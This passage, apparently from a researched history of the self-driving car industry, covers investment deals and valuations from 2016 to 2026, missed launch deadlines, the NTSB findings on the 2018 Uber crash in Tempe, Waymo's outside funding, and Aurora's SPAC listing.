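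A separate deal that month supports this. Toyota and the parts supplier Denso put $667 million into Uber's self-driving unit, and SoftBank's Vision Fund put in $333 million, according to Digital Trends. The price implied a value of more than $7 billion for the unit, less than a tenth of what Uber wanted for the whole company. The $1 billion was also enough to cover more than two years of the unit's spending at the 2018 rate, just as public shareholders were about to start looking at Uber's losses.

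Those losses give reason to doubt the 20% margin in the worked example. Despite being one of the largest ride-hailing companies in the world, Uber made an adjusted loss of $1.85 billion on revenue of $11.27 billion in 2018. A company with a driverless fleet would not have to pay drivers, but if several companies had such fleets, they would probably pass much of the saving on to passengers.

### The $80 billion that mostly wasn't research

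By the fall of 2017, journalists had a figure for the boom of about $80 billion. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017) counted more than 160 deals between August 2014 and June 2017. The researchers searched press reports, company filings and a database of start-ups, and wrote that the announced amounts "approach $80 billion", though their heading read "More than $80 billion invested".

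Ausick (2017), in *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years*, put the three-year total at $76 billion, most of which came from two purchases of chip companies. The chipmaker Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, a large supplier of chips to carmakers, accounted for $47 billion, and Intel's purchase of Mobileye added $15.3 billion. Without these two, the total is between $14 billion and $18 billion. Even that includes $3 billion that German carmakers paid for the mapping company HERE, and Apple's $1 billion investment in Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company with human drivers.

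The largest item in the Brookings total was Qualcomm's deal to buy NXP, which Qualcomm abandoned in July 2018 when it could not get approval from China. Qualcomm had only "agreed to acquire" NXP, in the words of the US International Trade Commission (USITC), although Ausick wrote that it had paid for the company.

Even when a buyer completes a purchase, the money goes mainly to the company's previous owners rather than to research, as it did when General Motors bought Cruise.

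The count also missed a great deal, because companies rarely publish what they spend on driverless cars internally and Brookings searched only English-language sources. A better guide to development costs is The Information's *Money Pit*, which calculated that about 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion over several years and earned little or no revenue from it. Waymo, Cruise and Uber accounted for half, and Apple, Baidu, Ford and Toyota for most of the rest. This total is only a fifth of the Brookings figure, even though it covers a somewhat later period.

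The Brookings researchers expected investment in 2018 alone to be substantially more than the $80 billion invested over the previous three years. They based this forecast on a rising trend, but two unusually large purchases had produced much of the rise.

### A sensible gamble?

Templeton thought $16 billion was very little to spend on a business that might take in trillions. The worked example partly supports his view. If the market ends up with two winners, each worth $112 billion today, their combined value is $224 billion, and $16 billion is a fair price for a 7% chance that anyone succeeds. If success takes eight years longer, the chance has to be about 22% to justify the same spending. Many well-informed people in 2018 would have put it higher than that.

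A gamble can make sense for an industry but be a poor one for most of the companies in it. With 30 companies and two winners, the average company has a one in 15 chance of winning even if the technology is certain to work. For a company with an average team, the 5% in the example therefore requires a 75% chance that driverless taxis become a large business within 12 years. For one with a weak team, that chance would have to be even higher.

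Templeton's readers objected that his trillions were revenue rather than profit. He agreed that nobody makes trillions in profit, but said winners would still capture much of the value, because robotaxis would replace spending on cars, fuel, insurance and parking. That is a fair argument that the market would be large, but it doesn't establish how much of the value competition would leave for the winners.

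Another objection is that the participants did not talk like people making a long-odds bet. Someone who gives a project a 5% chance expects it to fail, but Ronen spoke as if success was only a question of timing, and General Motors gave a launch date one year away. However, people selling shares or announcing partnerships have every reason to sound confident. The contract is better evidence of what SoftBank believed than these statements are. Under its terms, SoftBank held back 60% of its money until Cruise was ready for commercial use, as a careful gambler would.

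### Paid for size

Another explanation is the incentives of investment fund managers. They usually collect a yearly fee based on the size of the fund and a share of any profits. A larger fund therefore pays its managers more even if its investments do no better, and managers who can show early gains can more easily raise their next fund.

Robohub reported that the Vision Fund closed with $93 billion from SoftBank, the state funds of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, Apple and others, and was spending quickly. To invest that much in five years, a fund has to invest about $360 million every week. Driverless car companies were attractive to a fund of this size, whatever their odds of success, because they were among the few young companies that could use a billion dollars, since they planned to put thousands of expensive cars on the road.

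Cruise also produced gains on paper before it had launched its service. Between SoftBank's first investment and the May 2019 round, the value of each share rose by roughly 47%, ignoring any new shares for employees, a gain of about $420 million on a payment of $900 million. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a similar point about another technology, arguing that venture capital thrives on companies with no immediate profits and that its investors treat uncertainty as an advantage.

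This shows that fund managers had a motive, but not that it drove their decisions. SoftBank had agreed not to sell its Cruise shares for seven years without General Motors' consent, an odd choice for an investor that only wanted a quick gain. It could also have lost money. More importantly, most of the $16 billion did not come from funds. Alphabet, Apple, Baidu, Ford and Toyota were large companies with money of their own. Managers' pay might help explain why investors valued Cruise and Uber so highly, but Google had been paying for its cars for years before the Vision Fund existed.

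### The cost of staying out

Executives at these large companies had their own jobs to think about. In May 2017 Ford dismissed its chief executive, Mark Fields, partly because he had not moved fast enough toward driverless cars, according to *Is Google's Waymo Really Worth $70 Billion?* (Ausick, 2017). Fields had committed $1 billion to Argo AI only three months earlier. Other chief executives could reasonably conclude that spending too little was riskier for them than spending too much. An executive who stayed out would take the blame if driverless cars succeeded, whereas nobody would stand out if they failed, because every carmaker would have wasted money.

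Brookings observed that every major carmaker wanted to be early, or at least to avoid falling behind. Research on technology hype reviewed by Belsunces Gonçalves describes how inflated promises make an opportunity seem about to close, so people invest before checking the claims. General Motors agreed to buy Cruise in less than six weeks, which fits this pattern. SoftBank's investment fits it less well because it followed months of checks.

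The best reply is that such fear is reasonable if the leader will take most of the market, in which case an outsider can't tell a frightened executive from a calculating one. Some carmakers also resisted, although they had read the same forecasts as General Motors. Hetzner wrote in 2022 that Mercedes-Benz and BMW had been content to stay out of robotaxis, and most carmakers preferred to sell driver assistance to private buyers.

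### Promises that attract money

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarizes a well-known 2006 paper on the sociology of expectations, in which Mads Borup and colleagues argued that promising a technology helps create the conditions for it. A promise attracts money, skilled people and public acceptance, which make it more likely to come true.

In the years after 2016, companies, investors and analysts could each point to the others as evidence that driverless cars were a good bet, though much of that evidence came from the same few promises. Intel published a forecast of a vast market, which made its purchase of Mobileye look wise. Analysts assumed similarly vast markets when they valued Waymo. In the fall of 2017, Brookings cited the heavy investment alongside a consensus that wide use was years rather than decades away. The next year, SoftBank's money helped Cruise hire more engineers,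 which made Cruise's plans more believable to Honda.

Vague promises worked especially well. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who study technology bubbles, periods when investors push prices far above what the companies can go on to earn. They found that when nobody yet knows how a new technology will make money, each investor can imagine a version they like. On the call with SoftBank, Ammann listed rides, deliveries, in-car services for passengers and data sales as possible businesses for Cruise. The blurred line between level 4 and level 5 helped in the same way, because investors could use "self-driving" to mean either a taxi fleet in San Francisco or a car that would replace every driver in the country.

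Tennant and Stilgoe (2021), in *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, drew on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others. They describe a common story in which an infallible machine replaces an error-prone human, and argue that it hides how much the cars depend on the world around them. Barra told investors this story in 2018, when she said human error caused 94% of traffic deaths. That statistic leaves out any new mistakes that software might make. *Sociotechnical expectations of vehicle automation in the UK trucking sector*, based on 61 interviews, looks at what individuals in the freight business expected, because earlier research had concentrated on widely shared hopes. It treats expectations as a way to overcome uncertainty as well as a source of hype, so even an inaccurate promise can be useful.

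This explanation shows well how money and people gathered around driverless cars. It is weaker on what happened next, which depended on whether the cars could drive themselves. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers at the British start-up Wayve, argued that capital had been available and that the main obstacle was software that could not easily cope with new situations, rather than regulation or the cost of the cars. Wayve was selling a different approach, so it had a reason to say this, but Morgan Stanley had also blamed slow technical progress when it cut its estimate for Waymo.

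Investors had been warned about this kind of disappointment decades earlier. In 1984, when the US military was paying for an earlier generation of driverless vehicles, the computer scientist Drew McDermott imagined funding for artificial intelligence collapsing within five years "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

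## Missed deadlines and a fatal crash, 2018 to 2020

Driverless cars did "fail to roll" on schedule, but the funding collapse McDermott had imagined did not happen. Between 2018 and 2020, companies postponed their launches, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and the head of Waymo said a car able to drive itself everywhere was impossible. In the same years, SoftBank and Honda invested in Cruise, Uber raised $1 billion for its self-driving unit, and Waymo took money from outside investors for the first time.

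### Promises and results

Companies set many of the best-known deadlines in 2016 and 2017, when they were competing hard for engineers and investors. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprinted the press release in which Mark Fields said he expected driverless cars to change society as much as Ford's moving assembly line had. General Motors gave investors its date in November 2017. Dan Ammann told them that one driverless car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, against about $30,000 for an ordinary car, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). Krafcik went further that year, saying, "It's not happening in 2020, it's happening today." The remark appears in a CNBC list of Waymo's public statements, which Low (2019) reposted in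 *Even Waymo Now Admits Self-Driving Cars Are Overhyped*.

| Company and date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2014 | A small pilot in California within a couple of years, in cars with no steering wheel | One blind passenger rode alone in Austin in 2015; no public pilot in California by 2016 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals, in high volume and carrying paying passengers in 2021 | No such car entered service in 2021 |
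| Waymo, November 2017 | Rides without test drivers for the public near Phoenix within months | Paid rides from December 2018, at first with safety drivers; thousands of rides without them by March 2020 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis without safety drivers in several dense US cities in 2019 | Postponed in July 2019 with no new date |
| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day | About 2,500 cars in early 2026, after a year averaging 38,000 paid trips a day |

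The Jaguar plan missed by the widest margin. It called for "up to 20,000" cars, which set no minimum. Waymo (2018) expected them "in the next few years", while Jaguar Land Rover (2018) gave the timeframe as the first two years of production. For 20,000 cars to make the planned million trips a day, each would have to make 50, or one every 29 minutes around the clock. eWeek's *Waymo Eyes $16B Raise at Roughly $110B Valuation* put Waymo's paid trips in 2025 at just over 14 million, which the planned fleet would have covered in two weeks.

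General Motors' date was also conditional. Ammann said Cruise would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change," according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. By July 2019 he was running Cruise, and he postponed the launch because the cars needed more testing. When asked for a new date, he said through a spokesman, "As soon as possible," according to Krisher's *GM's Cruise delays autonomous ride service beyond 2019*.

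Regulators caused some of the delay. Claims Journal's *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019* (2019) noted that General Motors had been waiting more than a year for federal officials to act on its request to test cars without steering wheels. But Cruise could have launched its service in cars with ordinary controls, as Waymo did.

Cruise had enough money to keep going despite the delay. It had raised $7.25 billion in the previous year, about ten times its 2018 loss, although Honda was spreading its part over 12 years and SoftBank was holding some back. Cruise also kept its place among the leaders, because its rivals were late too. Ford's new chief executive, Jim Hackett, had already said that the industry overestimated how soon the cars would arrive, and Tesla was missing deadlines for the cars it sold to private owners. As costs rose, carmakers began sharing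 them. Volkswagen agreed to invest in Argo alongside Ford in the same month that Cruise gave up its target date, and BMW and Daimler had also formed partnerships.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV driving itself on Uber's software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

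The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then switched between the two several times. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, it classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

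Each change of label also erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated her either as stationary or as traffic going straight ahead in the next lane. It did not predict that she would be directly in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

By then it was nearly too late, but the car had had enough room to stop. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly its system could brake, stopping from 44 miles per hour takes about 140 feet. The car was still about 160 feet away when the software first labeled her a bicycle. Better software could have stopped the car in time without exceeding those limits.

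Uber had also restricted what the car could do in an emergency. When the software detected one, it waited a second before braking, while it checked the danger and gave the safety driver time to act. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. If braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the system sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

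The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that the radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the system would probably have done worse on the road. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

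All of this left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, as the main protection. Police found that she had been watching the talent show The Voice, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. She told federal investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time, and her account was streaming a show throughout the trip. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

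Investigators gave the inattention of the car's operator, Vasquez, as the probable cause of the crash, but criticized Uber for making it likely and failing to catch it. Until the fall of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record how the system behaved. Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and people supervising a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it, as Google had seen with its own employees five years earlier.

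Uber had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules and fired nine. It had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. The investigators also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, which may have been due to drugs impairing her judgment.

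Keeping a second employee in each of Uber's 40 test cars in Tempe for 16 hours a day would have cost about $4.7 million a year in wages, at the $20 an hour that Google had offered test drivers in Arizona. That is about 1% of the $457 million Uber spent on driverless cars and its other technology programs in 2018.

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Outside investors still agreed to put $1 billion into the self-driving unit four months later, but Uber sold it in 2020.

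### Krafcik rules out level 5

In November 2018 Krafcik sounded much more cautious than he had a year earlier. He told a conference on November 13 that the technology was "really, really hard" and that driverless cars would always have constraints, according to Bloomberg's *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018). He did not foresee one that could work in all weather without some input from its user.

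Eight days later, CNN (2018) published an interview in which he said level 5 was impossible. He called it "a somewhat unreasonable expectation" and "sort of not even necessary," since people rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago, Chile. He said Waymo's cars would work in designated areas on familiar roads, and those areas would grow.

The Chilean example is a poor one because level 5 only requires a car to go where a competent person could drive. No road crosses the jungle between Panama and Colombia, so a human can't drive to Santiago either. Ordinary trips, such as taking an unmapped road to a cabin or getting to the airport in heavy snow, are harder cases. A taxi company can decline those trips, but a car's owner may need the car most at those times, so Krafcik's argument works only for a product like Waymo's.

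Waymo had not lowered its engineering goal, which Fortune (2017) had reported in January 2017 as level 4. But later that year Krafcik announced that "fully self-driving cars are here", which could be true of a few suburbs and still lead listeners to expect much more. In October 2019 another Waymo executive, Tekedra Mawakana, complained of hype that was "sort of unmanageable". The CNBC article that Low reposted said that no company had done more than Google to create the hype.

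In December 2018, about two weeks after the CNN interview, Waymo opened its paid service, Waymo One, in the suburbs of Phoenix. At first it served a limited group of customers, with safety drivers in the cars. By September 2019 it had at least 1,000 users, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019), and many cars still had someone behind the wheel.

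### The march of nines

People who rode in Waymo's cars had good reason to expect faster progress. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, took an early ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the drive had been perfect and had made him think a product was very close. That ride and his five years at Tesla left him "very unimpressed by demos."

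Karpathy described the work that follows a good demonstration as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He estimated that his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years.

Suppose that every trip is ten miles long, and that a failure means a crash unless a person steps in.

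| Trips without a failure | Miles per failure | Chance that ten demonstration rides all go well |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 35% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 99.999% | 1,000,000 | 99.99% |

Templeton's figures for human drivers imply an accident every 500,000 to 1 million miles, so only the last car is about as safe as a person. An investor who takes ten rides in each will almost certainly see no difference between the last car and the third, which fails 100 times as often. At the pace Karpathy remembered, getting from the first row to the last would take roughly seven to ten years. Ammann may have been right about Cruise's rate of improvement in 2017 but still set an impossible date, because he also needed to know how many nines were left.

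The work does not get easier, because the remaining failures come from many different situations, each of them rare. Engineers usually have to find a failure before they can fix it. CNN reported that Waymo's cars were covering 25,000 miles a day in late 2018. At that rate, they would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation about every 40 days and a once-in-100-million-miles situation about every 11 years. Simulation helps, and Waymo had run more than 10 billion simulated miles by March 2020, but engineers still have to know what to simulate.

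Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash, with safety drivers ready to correct them. A visitor who rode along once would almost certainly have had an uneventful trip. Yet Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks there. The fatal crash combined a pedestrian, a bicycle, a street at night and an employee looking at a phone, all of them ordinary. Uber could fix the flaw fairly quickly once it knew about it. In a simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software recognized Herzberg and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

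Karpathy's rule is rough: he gave no measurements and wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three. If each nine involves ten times as many kinds of situation, it might take ten times the work, so the effort can stay constant only if the tools keep improving. Patel raised the possibility that later nines could come faster, because much of the early work went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models may supply ready-made. Karpathy doubted that they supplied as much as Patel thought. Karpathy's account still fits Dolgov's description of Google's project, which solved the first 90% of the problem in two years and then spent many more years on the rest.

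### Buying Waymo at a lower price

Analysts were slower than Krafcik to lower their expectations. Morgan Stanley's $175 billion estimate for Waymo stood for ten months after he ruled out level 5. When the bank cut it to $105 billion in September 2019, its analysts gave slower progress in freight as one reason. They also expected lower profits from rides while safety drivers remained in the cars. But Brian Nowak stayed optimistic about the long-term profits of any company that came to dominate the business.

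In March 2020, CleanTechnica's *Waymo, Worth Way Less Than First Thought, Is Pondering Its Future* (2020) cited a Financial Times report that participants in Waymo's first outside funding round were discussing a valuation of $30 billion. Waymo declined to confirm a number, according to Axios' *Waymo raises $2.25 billion to fuel its self-driving tech plans* (2020).

If the figure is right, it was 83% below Morgan Stanley's peak estimate. Nobody lost the $145 billion difference, because no one had bought shares at the higher price. New investors also have a strong reason to bargain for a low price, while analysts do not have to pay the prices they estimate.

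Waymo announced a $2.25 billion funding round on March 2, 2020, and had raised the total to $3.2 billion by July, according to Waymo (2020). At a $30 billion valuation, that would buy roughly a tenth of the company. The private equity firm Silver Lake, Canada's public pension fund and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, led the round. The parts maker Magna, the car dealer AutoNation and Alphabet also invested. The fund managers T. Rowe Price and Fidelity joined in May, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet's Self-Driving Firm Scores $3 Billion Venture Funding Round* (2020).

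Alphabet could have kept funding Waymo alone, but it wanted to share the cost. Ruth Porat said outside investors would also help Waymo be more disciplined, according to South China Morning Post's *Alphabet's self driving unit Waymo raises US$2.25 billion*. Silver Lake and the Canadian fund each got a seat on a new operating board, which gave Waymo its first outside oversight. Krafcik said Waymo might one day become fully independent, according to Claims Journal's *Alphabet's Waymo Raises $2.25 Billion For Driverless Cars* (2020). Having shareholders who had already agreed on a price would make that easier.

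The investors had better evidence than the buyers had in 2016. Waymo had given thousands of rides with nobody behind the wheel, in an area larger than San Francisco, and Silver Lake's Egon Durban said no other company had a public self-driving ride service. Durban was promoting his own investment, but the driverless rides were a real advance over a test car with an employee ready to take over. Waymo's announcement listed what the company had done and gave no launch date for another city.

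The lower price also mattered. In the worked example, a company certain to have 10% of a $2 trillion market after 12 years was worth $112 billion. Paying $30 billion therefore made sense if the chance of success was at least 27%, before counting what the company still had to spend. Those odds were optimistic but defensible for the leader. If success took 20 years, the chance would have to be at least 82%, so investors were still betting heavily on the timing.

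Some of Waymo's investors could wait longer than a typical venture fund, or had other reasons to invest. A national pension fund and a state fund do not have to return their money within ten years. Magna was already helping to fit Waymo's equipment into minivans, and AutoNation, which put in only $50 million, planned to use Waymo's vans to deliver parts. With Alphabet's continued support, Waymo was also unlikely to run out of money before the technology was ready, a danger for any independent start-up.

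The bet has paid off so far, at least on paper. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported a valuation of $126 billion in February 2026, including the new money. Excluding that money, Waymo was worth about 3.7 times its reported 2020 valuation. The first outside investors had therefore gained up to 25% a year, before accounting for shares issued in between. The company was still worth less than Morgan Stanley had estimated in 2018.

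## Stock market listings, sales and closures, 2020 to 2024

Waymo's new investors in 2020 could count on Alphabet to keep paying if progress was slow. Uber had no parent company to fund it, the pandemic had cut its ride business, and it wanted to turn a profit by the end of 2021. Over the next four years, Uber, Lyft, Ford, Apple and General Motors stopped trying to build driverless taxis or cars of their own.

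### Uber pays a start-up to take its cars

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), was burning about $500 million a year and would run out of money by the end of 2021, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). SoftBank, the venture capital firm Benchmark and other investors had spent months privately urging Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, to reconsider the project.

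On December 7, 2020, Uber agreed to transfer ATG to Aurora. Chris Urmson had founded the start-up in 2017 with Sterling Anderson, who had run Tesla's Autopilot program, and Drew Bagnell, one of the scientists Uber had hired from Carnegie Mellon in 2015. Uber was paying Aurora, although headlines called the deal a sale. According to Uber's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2020), it would invest $400 million in cash in Aurora and end up with about 26% of the company. ATG's outside investors and the employees who stayed would get about another 14%.

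At the $10 billion valuation that Chapman and Hull reported for Aurora, the combined 40% was worth $4 billion. Part of that paid for Uber's $400 million, so ATG itself fetched only $3.6 billion, about half its 2019 valuation, all of it in shares of a private company. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) treated the full $4 billion as ATG's value and put it 45% below the price of the 2019 investment. Even the $3.6 billion depended on a generous price for Aurora, which investors had valued at a little over $3 billion the year before. If Aurora's own business was still worth $3 billion, ATG fetched about $1.6 billion.

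The Information put Uber's spending on ATG, its self-driving unit, at $2.5 billion over five years. It had also reported that ATG's car could not drive more than half a mile without a problem. A problem did not necessarily mean a crash, but such a car was years away from working without a safety driver. It therefore made sense for Uber to pay $400 million to leave, which was less than ATG would have spent in another year.

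Uber also recorded a $1.6 billion gain from the deal in early 2021, which accounted for most of the fall in its net loss from $2.93 billion to $108 million, according to Fox Business' *Uber gross bookings hit all-time high of $19.5B as economy reopens*. The gain came from swapping ATG for Aurora shares and brought in no cash.

Aurora had about 600 employees and was taking over Uber's ATG unit, which had 1,200. According to Aurora's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), former ATG staff who stayed could keep earning their Uber shares for a year, and severance cost $15.8 million. Aurora agreed to launch its cars on Uber's network. Travis Kalanick had said Uber could not survive unless it was among the leaders in driverless cars, but his successor was betting that Uber could rely on another company to build them.

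### Lyft sells Level 5

Lyft reached the same conclusion four months later, in April 2021, when it agreed to sell its Level 5 division to Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, for about $550 million. Unlike Uber, Lyft would receive cash, with $200 million paid upfront and $350 million over five years (Woven Planet, 2021).

Lyft expected the sale of its self-driving unit to Toyota to save $100 million a year and bring an adjusted profit one quarter sooner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft to sell autonomous-driving unit in $550-million Toyota deal* (2021). It had no food delivery business to make up for the rides it lost in the pandemic. Analysts who spoke to its managers said Lyft no longer thought it had to develop the technology itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lyft is selling its self-driving car unit for $550 million* (2021). Lyft had some evidence for this view, since it had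 already sold more than 100,000 rides in self-driving cars through its app, mostly in Las Vegas in cars from Motional, a Hyundai-backed company. It kept about two dozen engineers and product managers to connect other companies' cars to the app.

All 300 of the division's employees moved to Woven Planet, so Toyota paid about $1.8 million per employee. General Motors had paid roughly eight times as much per employee for Cruise in 2016.

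### How Aurora reached the stock market

Aurora now had a much larger payroll and no product to sell. It raised money by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that sells its shares before it has a business. The SEC's *What You Need to Know About SPACs*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator, describes the usual steps. In Aurora's case they went as follows:

1. The SPAC's founders, called sponsors, sold units to the public at $10 each. Reinvent Technology Partners Y, whose sponsors included LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, raised $977.5 million in March 2021. Each unit contained one share and an eighth of a warrant. A whole warrant gives its holder the right to buy another share later, in this case for $11.50.
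2. The money went into a trust. Sponsors usually have two years to find a company to merge with, and must return the money if they fail.
3. In July 2021 Reinvent and Aurora agreed that Aurora was worth $11 billion. Reinvent would pay its owners in new shares, counted at $10 each.
4. A group of large investors promised to buy another 100 million shares at $10, for $1 billion.
5. Reinvent's shareholders voted on the merger. Each could also take back $10 a share from the trust instead of becoming a shareholder in Aurora. They redeemed about 77% of the shares, withdrawing $755 million.
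6. The merger closed on November 3, 2021. The next day anyone with a brokerage account could buy Aurora shares.

The withdrawals left $223 million in the trust, less than a fifth of the $1.22 billion that Aurora raised. More than half of the other $1 billion came from investors who already owned part of Aurora. The merger therefore brought in little money from the general public at first, but it later allowed existing owners to sell their shares and Aurora to raise more on the stock market.

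The withdrawals are not strong evidence that investors disliked Aurora. Reinvent's shares last traded at $9.94 on the day of the vote, so a shareholder who wanted to leave did slightly better by redeeming than by selling. But investors who thought Aurora was a bargain at $10 would have kept their shares.

Sponsors have a reason to merge even when the price is too high, because they typically get 20% of the SPAC's shares for very little and those shares are worthless without a merger. FreightWaves' *PACCAR, Volvo invest in self-driving tech company Aurora’s $10.6B SPAC* reported that Reinvent's sponsors accepted a smaller stake and would keep three quarters of it only if the share price reached targets of $15, $17.50 and $20. They also put $75 million of new money into the deal.

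### Selling the year 2027

A company that lists its shares in the usual way rarely publishes long-range forecasts, because investors can sue over them. Lawyers thought SPAC mergers carried less of this risk, at least until the SEC tightened its rules in 2024. A company with no revenue could therefore ask investors to judge it by the revenue it expected years later.

FreightWaves reported that the deal valued Aurora's business, not counting its cash, at $10.6 billion, or 5.3 times its estimated revenue for 2027, which implies a revenue forecast of $2 billion. In its filing, Aurora told investors that its possible markets in trucking, passenger travel and local delivery totaled $9.4 trillion.

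Aurora (2021) planned to launch driverless trucks by late 2023 and a ride-hailing service in 2024, and expected its money to last into 2024. Even on schedule, it would have had only months of money left after launching the trucks. The trucks did not start until May 2025, and Jain and Rajput (2026) reported that analysts expected revenue of $3.6 million for that year. At the roughly $348,500 of revenue per truck they cite, $2 billion of revenue would take about 5,700 trucks. In May 2026, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) set a goal of just over 200 trucks by the end of the year.

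Analysts have since moved their forecast of a boom to 2030, when they expect $3.1 billion in revenue and a fleet of 12,248 trucks. Even if Aurora meets its 2026 goal, its fleet would have to grow about 60-fold in four years to reach that size.

### What higher interest rates did

Aurora's shares fell 81% from the start of 2022 to early September, according to *Aurora CEO Floats Possible Sale to Apple or Microsoft* in Transport Topics. A month later, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the shares had lost more than 85% since the previous year and that the company was worth less than $3 billion.

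Rising interest rates were part of the cause. As the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% at the end of 2021 to about 4% in October 2022. An investor who can earn more on a safe bond wants a higher return for taking a risk. Suppose she wanted 15% a year before, as in the earlier valuation example, and now wants 17.5%. The table shows how much she would pay for $1 billion that is certain to arrive later.

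| Years until the $1 billion arrives | Value today at 15% | Value today at 17.5% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $870 million | $851 million | 2% |
| 5 | $497 million | $446 million | 10% |
| 12 | $187 million | $144 million | 23% |
| 20 | $61 million | $40 million | 35% |

The change barely affects the value of a carmaker that earns most of its profit in the next few years, but it cuts the value of a company whose profits start in the 2030s by a quarter or more, even if that company meets every deadline.

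Interest rates explain only part of Aurora's fall. In the 12-year case, an investor would have to require a return of about 35% a year for the value to drop by 85%. The actual rise in rates and Aurora's one-year postponement of its trucks together cut the value by about a third. For the value to drop by 85%, investors must also have lowered the payoff they expected from Aurora by more than three quarters, because they thought success was less likely, the business would be smaller or getting there would cost more.

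Klausner and Ohlrogge (2023), in *Was the SPAC Crash Predictable?*, blame the crash on the structure of SPACs. They argue that a $10 share in a typical SPAC has much less than $10 of cash behind it, because of the sponsors' cheap shares, the warrants and the bankers' fees. If only $5 is left, the target company's owners will demand twice as many shares, and SPAC shareholders who stay in will end up with about $5 a share. In 47 mergers from January 2019 to June 2020, the average cash per share, after allowing for the warrants, was $4.10. The 243 SPACs that merged over the next 18 months traded at an average of $3.85 by December 2022. They had done 44% worse than the Nasdaq index, which higher interest rates had also hurt.

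This explanation fits the average SPAC better than it fits Aurora. After fees of about $80 million, and counting the warrants at their market price of $2.40, Reinvent and the large investors contributed roughly $8.50 in cash for each of their shares. The large investors' $1 billion offset most of the dilution. On this measure, the SPAC's costs account for a loss of about 15%, far less than Aurora's shares lost.

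The low share price also meant Aurora would have to sell more of the company to raise money. Raising $1.5 billion would have required selling about 12% of it at its $11 billion valuation, but a third at $3 billion. In an August 2022 memo for his board, which he sent to staff by mistake, Urmson wrote that he did not expect a chance in the next six months to raise enough for another year of operations. Aurora had money until mid-2024, but its manufacturing partners had fallen behind schedule.

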